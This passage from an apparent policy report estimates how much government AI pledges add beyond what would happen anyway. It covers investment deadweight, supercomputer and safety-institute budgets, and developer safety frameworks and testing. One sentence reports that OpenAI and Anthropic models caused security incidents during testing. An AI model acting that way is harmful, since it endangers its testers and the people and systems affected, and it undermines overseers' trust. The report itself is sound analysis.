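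Two days after Macron's announcement, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI. Some €150 billion was to come from companies and investors, who had launched their own initiative the day before. The Commission said its initial contribution would come from existing programmes, such as Digital Europe and the research fund Horizon Europe. Adding the European total to the French one risks counting money twice, because the same investor's money for a French data centre could appear in both.

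### From gross to additional

Economists who evaluate public spending have a simple method for cutting such figures down to size:

additional = gross × (1 − deadweight) × (1 − displacement)

Gross investment is the whole sum announced. Deadweight is the share of it that firms would have spent anyway. Displacement is the share of the remainder offset by losses elsewhere in the country, for example when a new data centre hires electricians or takes up grid capacity that another project would have used.

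Suppose a government announces £1 billion of private investment, and analysts put deadweight at 70 percent and displacement at 20 percent. Then £700 million would have come anyway, leaving £300 million. That £300 million displaces £60 million from other projects, so the net gain is £240 million. A common mistake is to add the two percentages and take 90 percent off the total, which gives £100 million. This is too low because displacement applies only to the £300 million. The other £700 million would have displaced just as much without the government's involvement.

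| Deadweight | No displacement | 20% displacement | 50% displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £500m | £400m | £250m |
| 70% | £300m | £240m | £150m |
| 90% | £100m | £80m | £50m |

Raising deadweight by ten percentage points lowers the £240 million estimate by £80 million, while raising displacement by ten points lowers it by £30 million. Analysts with limited time should therefore spend most of it estimating deadweight.

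Analysts should estimate deadweight, the investment that would have happened without the government's involvement, from the individual projects in an announcement. For example, a £1 billion announcement might include £400 million that the firm had already committed by contract, £400 million for a site with planning permission but no building contract, and £200 million for a site that needs a power line only the government can approve. The first part is all deadweight. For the second, if developers built 30 out of 40 similar sites that no minister announced, that suggests a deadweight of 75 percent, or £300 million. The third part has none. Total deadweight is £700 million, or 70 percent of the announcement.

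The gross figure should be what firms actually spend, but on the day of an announcement governments have only the announced figure. If spending later falls short, the estimate of additional investment should not be scaled down in proportion, because the projects most likely to fall through are the ones that nobody had settled beforehand. Suppose a £1 billion announcement includes £700 million of deadweight and a new £200 million site that fails because its power line is never built. Deadweight rises from 70 percent of the original total to 87.5 percent of the remaining £800 million. With 20 percent displacement, additional investment falls by two thirds, from £240 million to £80 million, although total investment falls by only a fifth.

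### Evidence for the deadweight rate

The most direct approach is to ask the firms. The British committee did so in February 2026, when it questioned Microsoft and CoreWeave about the Technology Prosperity Deal. The deal, between Britain and the United States, accompanied a state visit in September 2025, around the time Microsoft announced an investment of about £23 billion. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, called the deal "helpful in focusing our attention" but said that other aspects of Britain's investment climate were perhaps more effective in unlocking investment. The deal was on hold by the time of the hearing, and he said Microsoft's investment would continue "irrespective" of it.

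That last remark is weaker evidence than it seems. A firm may carry on with a decision after the reason for it has gone, so carrying on does not show that it would have decided the same way without the deal. Milward's comment about the rest of the investment climate is more informative. Richardson's evidence on CoreWeave is clearer. He said the company had invested in Crawley and the Docklands before the deal existed, so the deal's deadweight for those two sites is 100 percent. The deal's effect on the third site, in Scotland, is less clear. Richardson said the announcement gave "reassurance and comfort" about that decision, but he gave no figure when the chair asked how this entered the company's calculation of returns.

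These answers concern one deal and do not show that British policy as a whole made no difference. The £1 billion may have depended on earlier policies that a different baseline would remove. A company hoping for subsidies also has reason to exaggerate what governments can do, and one speaking to politicians will rarely tell them that their agreement was worthless. A witness would therefore probably call the agreement "helpful" whether or not it affected the investment. Records made before anyone was thinking about the announcement are better evidence.

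Guidance to investors shows how much a firm planned to spend worldwide, and when, but shows little about any single country. Microsoft's £23 billion is about $30 billion at the exchange rate in Capacity's report. Spread evenly over four years, that is less than $8 billion a year, under 5 percent of the roughly $170 billion the company expects to spend in 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also reports the $170 billion figure. Microsoft could add or drop the whole British programme without visibly changing its guidance. The case for high deadweight is therefore strong on a firm-based baseline, but a territorial baseline for Britain needs local records.

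Guidance is also a forecast that firms can abandon. The four firms' combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capex, was $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Amazon's was minus $42 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 percent of its market value the day after its results. Both companies still told investors to expect higher capex in 2027, and Amazon's chief executive said "we can fund this plan". An analyst has good reason to use these statements in a baseline for 2027, but much less reason to use them for 2030.

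Contracts are firmer evidence of a company's spending plans than its guidance. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments for computing capacity, inventory and energy, more than four times its planned capex for the year. It had another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Chip orders in particular have long lead times, so an order placed before the base date is good evidence that a firm was going to spend the money, but it doesn't show where. About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which a firm can send to another country until it installs them. The remaining 35 percent went on data centres, which, as Milward told the committee, can't be moved.

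Planning files show the location of a project, the date of the application, the size of the building and often the developer's name. If a firm obtained permission two years before the government's announcement, the government is very unlikely to have prompted the application, though it may have helped the firm complete the project. But planning files don't show whether the firm has customers or a power supply. At Loughton, the developer had a site, an announced opening date and a famous tenant, but no prospect of enough electricity for years.

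Grid applications would help with that, but developers file many of them speculatively. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has complained about this and proposes to charge data-centre projects between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. For a 50-megawatt site like Loughton, the charge would be about £12 million to £36 million. If it is introduced, an accepted offer will be much better evidence of a serious plan, and analysts will have to treat applications from before and after the change differently.

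None of these records is enough on its own. If a firm had issued guidance, ordered chips, obtained planning permission and paid for a grid connection before the base date, it was almost certainly going to build, and the analyst can put deadweight near 100 percent. Guidance alone shows only that the firm was going to build somewhere. A lack of records from before the announcement does not show that the government caused the project, because private companies such as Nscale publish far less than listed ones. Nscale plans to list its shares in the United States, which would oblige it to disclose more about its contracts and customers.

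### When a government does change the decision

A government matters most when it controls something the firm can't buy, and electricity is the clearest case. CoreWeave's Scottish investment is in an AI Growth Zone, where the British government helps data-centre developers with power and planning. If the zone gave the site a grid connection years earlier than the firm could otherwise have had one, much of the £1.5 billion could be additional for Britain. CoreWeave will put its chips on a campus owned by another company, DataVita, so the analyst would have to find out what DataVita was going to build there anyway.

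Suppose a firm has money for one new European site and expects a return of 12 percent a year in Norway and 11 percent in Britain. The British government offers a faster grid connection, which raises the British return to 13 percent, and the firm chooses Britain. The entire investment is additional for Britain, but Norway loses the same amount, so total investment worldwide doesn't change. If the British return had already been 14 percent, the firm would have chosen Britain anyway, and the faster connection would have benefited the firm without attracting any investment. Governments seldom see these calculations, but they can ask for them before granting a subsidy. If a firm refuses to show that it needs the money, the government has a reason to withhold the subsidy.

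Scarce power also links the two percentages in the formula. Where the grid is full, a government that moves one data centre to the front of the queue changes what that firm can build, so deadweight is low. But another project then waits longer, so displacement is high. With 10 percent deadweight and 90 percent displacement, £1 billion falls to £90 million. New generating capacity or power lines avoid this, unless the grid company was going to build them anyway.

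Government decisions can also fail to stop firms from pausing or withdrawing investments. In April 2026, after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its British data-centre project, a member of Parliament asked how the ministry would prevent further withdrawals. Narayan (2026), in *AI Growth Zones*, answered that investment decisions are a matter for private companies. This is equally true when investments are announced, although ministers are more inclined to share the credit then.

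For subsidies, an analyst can also compare the additional private investment with the known public cost. The UK government expects one research programme to "crowd in" £1.5 billion of private spending with £500 million of public money. Crowding in means getting firms to spend money they otherwise wouldn't, so the £1.5 billion should by definition be additional. But if officials count everything that firms spend alongside the grants, the formula applies. With 70 percent deadweight and 20 percent displacement, the £1.5 billion becomes £360 million, less than the government put in. At that rate of displacement, deadweight must stay below about 58 percent for the programme to bring in at least one extra private pound for each public pound.

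## Institutes and budgets decided before the pledge

Ministers decide what the state spends and which public bodies it runs, so this part of the baseline should be easier to establish than private investment. But governments announce the same money several times before they spend it, and an analyst has to decide at which of those points a plan counts as something the government would have done anyway.

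### The ladder of certainty

A public plan becomes harder to abandon as it moves from a speech to actual spending.

| Step | What exists | Who can still stop it | Treatment in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | A promise, strategy or business case | The minister, by doing nothing | Leave out, or discount heavily |
| Budget line | Money allocated by the finance ministry | The next budget or government | Include for the years it covers |
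| Law | A vote on the money, or a statute creating the body | The legislature | Include, and assume that a body with its own statute continues |
| Contract | Suppliers or staff with legal claims | The government, at a price | Include in full |
| Spending | Paid bills | Nobody | Include, and use to check the earlier steps |

A plan should normally enter the baseline at the second step, provided the finance ministry allocated the money before the base date, because below that step nobody has had to give anything up to fund the plan. The steps don't always come in this order. A legislature can create a body and give it no money, and a ministry can run an institute for years without a statute.

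A government can set a total budget before deciding how to divide it. According to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, the British government set aside £86 billion for research and development in its 2025 Spending Review, which covers four financial years from 2026–27. In October 2025 the science ministry explained how it would divide its own £58.5 billion, of which £38.6 billion went to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. An analyst with a base date in September 2025 would have known the total but not how much any one laboratory would get. Annual budgets can also change partway through the year, as when the government asked Parliament during 2025–26 to raise the same ministry's day-to-day budget by 9.8 percent.

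Plans below the second step need a discount, which the analyst can estimate from the government's past record. Suppose that for next year an institute has £50 million under contract, £30 million in the budget and £20 million promised in a speech. If the government has always honoured its contracts, and has spent 90 percent of what it budgeted and 30 percent of what it promised in speeches, the baseline is 50 + 27 + 6 = £83 million. A pledge to spend £100 million then has a depth of £17 million. Counting only contracts would give a depth of £50 million, and counting all three amounts in full would give zero.

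The discounts depend on reliable spending records, because nobody can work out how often a government kept its promises if it doesn't know what it spent. France's public auditor, the Cour des comptes (2025), put state spending on the first phase of the country's AI strategy at €1.3 billion but found that officials had tracked it patchily.

### A supercomputer announced twice

In October 2023 the British government announced that the University of Edinburgh would host an exascale supercomputer, a machine that performs at least a billion billion calculations a second. It was to cost £800 million and start running in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. The new government cancelled the project on 2 August 2024, a month after an election. In spring 2024, an analyst building a baseline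 from announced plans would have expected Britain to have the machine by about the end of 2025.

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, defended the decision in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024). He said he had cut nothing, because the programme "did not exist in the first place". Nobody had been able to show him a document from his own department confirming the funding. Kyle had an interest in blaming his predecessors, but Sir Ian Chapman, who runs UKRI, later gave a compatible account in the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026). He said UKRI had written a business case for a new national supercomputer, but there was not enough room in the public finances to proceed, so the plan never reached a budget.

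Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports that the University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a new wing to house the machine, expecting the government to pay for the rest. That money was the university's own, and it came to less than 4 percent of the total.

The same decision provides a small test of the budget rule. The Herald reported that the government also withdrew £500 million of extra funding for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, but kept another £300 million for the scheme because that money was already in place. An analyst who counted only allocated money would have correctly included the £300 million and left out the other £1.3 billion. One case can't establish a rule, though, and unfunded plans are also the easiest for a new government to cancel.

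In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer at Edinburgh, which Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025) calls a "new investment". The machine would stand at the same university facility as the version announced in 2023. The 2023 version was to be 50 times faster than any existing British computer, and LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer* describes the new one as around 50 times more powerful than the current national machine. Adding the two announcements together would count £1.55 billion for one computer.

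Suppose Britain had presented the supercomputer as an international pledge in June 2025. A sensible baseline would have included an ordinary replacement for the existing national supercomputer. Edinburgh had already hosted three in succession, the government had set November 2026 as the closing date for the latest, and UKRI wanted a successor, so some replacement was likely sooner or later. If an ordinary one would have cost, say, £300 million, then £450 million of the £750 million pledge would have been additional. Compared with the 2023 announcement, the pledge would have offered £50 million less and a machine more than two years later, but that baseline counts a machine that had not been funded. Compared with the budget, the whole £750 million would have been new, but that baseline assumes Britain would otherwise have had no new national supercomputer.

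Outsiders had little warning of the revival. Thirteen days before Reeves's commitment, slides by Parsons (2025), who directs the Edinburgh centre, listed no news on the exascale project. Treasury officials, in the middle of a spending review, presumably knew more. An analyst trying to establish what was already decided should therefore ask for the ministry's bids and the Treasury's replies, since public documents will not show a decision until it is announced.

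The project is now at two stages at once. Builders completed the steel frame in September 2026, but EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre, expects to know who will supply the computer only in early 2027 and to start the service in the first quarter of 2028. Chapman had told MPs in June that it would be running in 2027. If Britain pledged in New York next May to open the machine by the end of 2028, the pledge would have no depth, because the service is already due to start before then. A pledge to open it in 2027 might have some depth.

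### Which institutes were new?

AI safety institutes cost far less than supercomputers, and a government can open one by renaming an existing team. To help show how much each country added, the table compares the institutes' dates with the Seoul declaration of May 2024, in which ten countries and the European Union endorsed one another's existing efforts to create or expand such institutes.

| Country | Earlier decision | Institute opened or named | Position at the Seoul summit | Main addition |
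|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Taskforce, April 2023 | 2 November 2023 | Operating | Funding promised to 2030, with a condition |
| Singapore | Research centre, 2022 | 22 May 2024 | Named on the summit's last day | A national role in AI testing |
| Canada | Budget, April 2024 | November 2024 | Funded but not open | The body and its money |
| France | Four existing bodies | 31 January 2025 | Bodies at work, no institute | Formal coordination |

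Britain's institute began as a taskforce with an initial £100 million. The prime minister announced the institute on 26 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described it to peers as "a more permanent structure" for the taskforce. It kept the taskforce's chair, advisory board and research team, while the work on public-sector uses of AI stayed in the ministry. The change was in how long it would last. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers promised to repeat the 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. A baseline for Bletchley should include the £100 million, which the government had committed before it announced the summit. The funding for later years is more likely to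 be something the summit added, because the host wanted an announcement to make.

Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* records that the centre already had S$50 million under a national research plan. The money was to last five years, and the centre worked on privacy technology as well as trustworthy AI. Suppose it spends S$10 million a year and moves S$4 million of that from privacy research to testing AI models. Spending on testing rises by S$4 million, but the country's total research spending stays the same. A pledge about AI safety has depth in this case, but there is less money for privacy research, which the pledge didn't mention. If the centre was going to test models anyway, the pledge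 has no depth. Six months before the designation, Singapore had agreed to develop tests jointly with Britain.

France went furthest in building an institute out of existing bodies. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) brings together the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the state's centre of expertise on digital platforms and the national testing laboratory, LNE. By then LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations (LNE, 2025). Officials explain in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* that the bodies had been cooperating on these questions for over a year and that INESIA has no legal personality. The French government called INESIA a first in Europe in the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), although Britain's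 institute had opened fifteen months earlier.

Coordination can still help. Four teams that share tests and computers may be able to examine models that none of them could have handled alone, and foreign institutes have a single office to contact. To measure the benefit, a reviewer would compare the number of evaluations of advanced models, and the number of staff who worked on them, before and after January 2025. Counting institutes would give a total of one, which doesn't show how much coordination helped.

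Canada comes closest to a new institution. Its federal budget of April 2024 provided C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, which opened that November. Whether any of this can be credited to the Seoul summit depends on the base date. If the analyst uses the day before the summit, the money was already in the budget and the declaration added no funding. But governments had known since Bletchley that South Korea would host the next meeting, so a base date in October 2023 leaves the Canadian budget outside the baseline. That doesn't prove the summit caused the spending. Canada had its own AI research institutes and its own reasons to act, and only the finance ministry's papers from that winter could show whether officials cited the meeting.

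Signing a declaration or joining a meeting is a poor guide to whether a country has an institute or has decided to open one. France was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, ten weeks before France's own institute, INESIA, opened. Australia also signed the declaration at Seoul and joined the network, but did not announce an institute until November 2025. Australia's baseline was therefore still "no institute" for at least a year after the declaration, and a pledge to open one in 2025 would have gone well beyond business as usual.

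### What is left to pledge

Once an institute exists, a pledge to have one is empty, but a government can still promise to do more with it.

Money is the obvious thing for a pledge to add. The 2025 Spending Review gave Britain's institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Ministers had promised in 2023 to keep funding at its 2024–25 level. If the taskforce's £100 million covered two equal years, that level was £50 million a year, and four more years would cost £200 million. On these assumptions, the Spending Review added £40 million to the earlier promise, before inflation. The government added another £120 million in its October 2026 Budget. If that covers the same years, the baseline for a pledge in 2027 is £360 million.

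The government announced the £120 million after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused security incidents during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Institute budgets may therefore rise in jumps after frightening events, and a flat baseline will be too low if more such events are likely. Some of the package was not new. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed new money for AI security but said the Budget "repackages existing money for quantum". The country's cybersecurity centre had announced the National Cyber Shield in May, five months before the Budget supplied £60 million for it, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). A baseline dated that summer should include the planned Shield at a discount but exclude the £60 million.

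If an institute is already funded, a pledge to open it by a deadline adds only the time the deadline saves. Canada opened its institute seven months after budgeting for it, so it could have met a Seoul pledge to open within a year without speeding up. If a pledge had brought the opening forward by three months, an institute with C$10 million a year would have done C$2.5 million of work sooner, but the five-year total would have stayed the same.

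Access to models can matter more than either, because even a well-staffed institute can't do much testing without models to examine. In 2023 leading companies had already promised the British taskforce priority access to their systems. When the institute replaced the taskforce, the ministry said only that it would seek the same access for the new body. The announcement therefore left Britain's access no better than before, and perhaps slightly worse for a while. Whether a new promise of access goes beyond the baseline depends on the agreements that developers have since signed.

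Lastly, a pledge can have depth without new money if it protects an institute from cuts. Suppose an institute receives £60 million a year and has a one-in-four chance of closing at the next spending review. Its expected budget after that review is £45 million, so a pledge that guaranteed the £60 million would have a depth of £15 million a year. Such a guarantee is hard to give. Emran Mian, the science ministry's top official, told MPs in June 2026 that the ministry had set only two ten-year budgets, for a quantum computing centre and a biology laboratory, and that it had needed explicit Treasury agreement to promise a quantum computer purchase beyond the current review period. Britain's institute is a directorate of that ministry, so a future minister could shrink it without asking Parliament to repeal anything. That would be harder if the institute had a ten-year budget or its own statute.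 A summit declaration probably would not protect it, since the government that inherited the exascale announcement dropped it within a month of taking office.

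## What developers already do for safety

Developers do most safety work themselves, before any AI safety institute sees a model. Governments still make pledges about that work, for example that their companies will test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, or hold back a model they cannot make safe. No finance ministry records what the companies would have done without a pledge, so analysts rely mostly on safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will look for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them.

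### Recording existing practice

The analyst first splits the pledge into separate duties, then records when each developer began each duty, how thoroughly it does the work, and what the evidence is. A published promise is weak evidence because it shows only what a company intended. A report on tests of a particular model is better, and an outside tester's account of the same model is better still.

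The stages that Levin and colleagues use for climate policies (implemented, adopted, planned) also apply to AI developers' safety measures, and a single framework can contain all three. Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels according to how much catastrophic harm they could cause, and each level has its own safety measures. Anthropic was already carrying out the measures for level 2, which covered the models of the time. It had committed to the level 3 measures but expected them to need intense research and engineering. It had not yet written the level 4 measures. A baseline from that autumn should therefore include level 2 in full, give less weight to level 3, and leave out level 4.

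### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. If nothing could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

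The companies also affirmed eight "current best practices", from red-teaming to using AI for the world's greatest challenges. These match, in the same order, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. Nine of the sixteen companies had already signed those commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This part of the Seoul text could therefore be new only for G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

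The duty to publish a framework was newer, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that three of the sixteen had already published detailed policies. OpenAI (2023) released its Preparedness Framework in December, and Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, announced Google DeepMind's four days before the Seoul commitments. On 20 May 2024 the record looked like this:

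| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 17 May 2024 |
| Risk thresholds | Safety levels, with level 4 undefined | Four grades in each of four risk categories | "Critical capability levels" in four areas |
| Rule for stopping | Pause training if safety measures fall behind | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" | Mitigation plan, with no clear promise to stop |
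| Stage | Level 2 measures in use | Beta version in force | Full implementation due by early 2025 |

METR found conditions for halting development or deployment in all three policies, including the newest, Google DeepMind's. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, objected that the Google DeepMind document contained no commitments. An analyst will credit the company with a duty to halt if any mention of halting counts, but not if a firm promise is required.

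Thoroughness varied even where all three developers did roughly the same thing. OpenAI planned new tests whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) more than doubled, while Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. If effective compute rose 36-fold, OpenAI would test about five times and Google DeepMind twice, although a yes-or-no measure of regular testing would record "yes" for both.

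By December 2025 the signatories had moved apart. The table combines METR's earlier count with the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Signatories of May 2024 | Before Seoul | December 2025 | Depth of the duty to publish | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Framework | Framework | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | None | Framework | 7 | 7 |
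| IBM, Samsung | None | Related document, but no framework for severe risks | 2 | Partial |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None | None | 4 | 0 |

Four more companies signed later. Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not done so by then.

### How much of this did Seoul cause?

The Seoul commitments led to at most seven new frameworks among the original signatories, and that figure assumes that none of the seven companies would have published one otherwise. But three of the sixteen signatories had already published frameworks, in September 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, or about one every four months. At that pace, about five more would have followed by December 2025, so the baseline would be eight frameworks instead of three, and the effect two instead of seven. Three dates are weak evidence of a trend, though,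 and Cohere and Naver probably had less reason to write a framework than the companies with the most capable models.

The timing suggests a larger effect. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which preserves a dated copy of METR's list, dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025 and Microsoft's to 8 February, both just before the Paris summit. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind published a second version of its own on 4 February. Companies that were about to publish anyway would be unlikely to have all chosen the same week, so the deadline at least led some to publish earlier.

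According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Magic, a small American developer, published its policy in July 2024, when it was not among the Seoul signatories. One company can't serve as a comparison group, and the summit may have influenced Magic anyway, but the case shows that a developer could see reasons to write a framework without having promised one.

The three early frameworks are also less independent of governments than their dates suggest. In October 2023, OpenAI (2023) told the organizers of the Bletchley summit that it was developing its framework, and linked the work to the White House commitments of that July. On publishing the framework, it described it as a further way of meeting those commitments. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) listed the same document first in its account of progress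 on Bletchley and Seoul. The framework came out five months before Seoul, so Seoul cannot have caused it. The White House commitments may have, but a company that wants to look responsive to governments has reason to credit them with plans it made on its own.

The Seoul summit might have prompted Google DeepMind's framework. The Effective Altruism Forum post expressed the hope that the company had rushed to publish before the summit, which would explain why the document was thin. If so, a base date of 20 May 2024 would include one of the summit's effects in the baseline. A base date just after Bletchley would avoid this and reduce the baseline from three frameworks to two. OpenAI's framework would still count, because the company had already announced that it was writing one. Anthropic's policy is the most likely to have come about without government influence, since the company credits the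 idea to the research group that later became METR. Even so, Anthropic noted that its level 2 measures overlapped significantly with its White House commitments.

For a national pledge, the analyst sorts the same record by country. The Seoul text defines a company's home government by the location of its headquarters. Nine of the sixteen first signatories are American, and seven of those had frameworks by December 2025. A US pledge that every American signatory would publish one would therefore add at most two frameworks to the baseline, from IBM and Inflection AI. A French pledge would concern Mistral, which had none, though an analyst would first have to check what European rules already require of it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. A Chinese pledge could therefore add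 three frameworks and still leave out DeepSeek, which never signed.

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for the developers of the most advanced models. Its duties are similar enough to companies' existing safety frameworks that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) prints measures from the code beside excerpts from those frameworks. One measure requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

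METR looked for nine elements in the twelve published policies:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
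| Accountability | 12 |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 |

Across twelve companies' policies, METR found 89 of a possible 108 elements (nine per policy), or about 82 percent. Cohere's policy lacked five elements, Naver's and Nvidia's four each, xAI's three, Magic's two and Amazon's one. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all nine. If the code required exactly these nine elements, those six companies would have nothing to add. Developers with no policy would have the most to do, such as Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, which Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked last for safety.

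This count probably makes the code look shallower than it is, because METR recorded whether a policy included an element, not how good it was. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) judged that Meta's and xAI's frameworks had limited scope and measurability, and that xAI did not specify how crossing a threshold would lead to safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that commitments also vary, with some developers prepared to delete a model's weights and others only to pause development. A code that demanded measurable tiers could therefore require real work from companies that already had thresholds.

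December 2025 is also the wrong date for the baseline, because the code could already have influenced developers by then. Google DeepMind had revised its framework that September, after the EU published the code, and other developers had watched the drafting. METR's August 2024 comparison is a safer baseline. It found these elements in the three policies it covered, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Using it means counting later frameworks as a possible effect of the code, although several came out just before the Paris deadline set at Seoul. If Meta wrote its framework because of Seoul, that framework counts as existing practice when measuring the code's effect.

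### Access before release

A record of official pre-release tests is better evidence of what developers do than an agreement to allow them. At Bletchley in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to such testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, almost six months later, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access. An analyst who entered all four agreements in a baseline that spring would have counted four developers as providing access when, by that account, only one was.

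The American record is better because by early 2025 it included tests as well as a signature. After OpenAI signed its agreement in August 2024, the American and British institutes tested two of its models, o1-preview and o1. For each of the five companies that had agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by May 2026, the record should also show which models the center tested, for how long, and whether it had access to them with their safeguards switched off. If the five companies release twelve frontier models in a year and the center tests eight of them before release, a pledge to test all twelve has a depth of four models, even though every company already has an agreement.

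Measured this way, the executive order of June 2026 has no depth, because a company can comply without giving the government any access. The order could still change how much access developers give. A developer with no agreement might offer access because the order gives it a standard procedure, or one that used to allow 10 days might allow 25. But a developer that would have given the government 45 days might treat the order's maximum of 30 as the normal amount. To measure the effect, a reviewer would need developers to disclose the length of access for each model before and after June 2026.

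### Why a compliance score is not an effect

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of promises by AI companies. It covers the eight White House commitments, which seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The study divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models before release, and scores all sixteen companies on public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

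The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a model, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. The 17 percent average fits the other figures, since three companies scored two thirds and the other two can have scored no more than one third.

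These scores measure how much companies do, or at least how much they disclose, but not how much the commitments changed their behaviour. Every company reported what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, because developers want customers to know. All sixteen got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by the American institute. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them make no models that generate either, so they had nothing to label. The automated search also covered everything companies had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that began that February could count towards a promise made in July.

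A company's compliance score can differ greatly from the effect of its commitments. For example, a hypothetical leading developer might already meet 24 of 30 indicators when it signs and meet 25 eighteen months later, for a score of 83 percent. Another company might go from 4 to 12 and score 40 percent. If neither would have changed without the commitments, the commitments led the first company to meet one more indicator and the second to meet eight more. Ranking the companies by compliance would put the first ahead, although the commitments had more effect on the second.

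The real scores are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged about 45 percent. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the gap, and suggest that the first group's practices already matched the commitments better. Governments usually invite the most prominent developers first, and those companies tend to need the fewest changes.

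Companies that lag on safety have more room to improve, but they may not use it. The Seoul pledge made the most difference to companies in the middle, which had no framework and then wrote one. Mistral and Inflection AI also had none, and the pledge required just as much change from them, but by December 2025 it had produced no framework from either. The quality of a company's response also matters. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) reprints a campaign group's finding that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had missed some part of the pledge when the Paris deadline passed. Some low scores mean little, because a company that mostly builds on other firms' models has few weights to protect.

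To estimate the commitments' effect from the scores, researchers would have to score the same companies as of June 2023 and then estimate how they would have developed by the end of 2024 without the commitments. Public documents could support the first step. For the second, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, to clarify whether they acted differently because of it. Companies have an interest in the answer, so reviewers should also ask for internal plans from before the promise.

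### When practice gets worse

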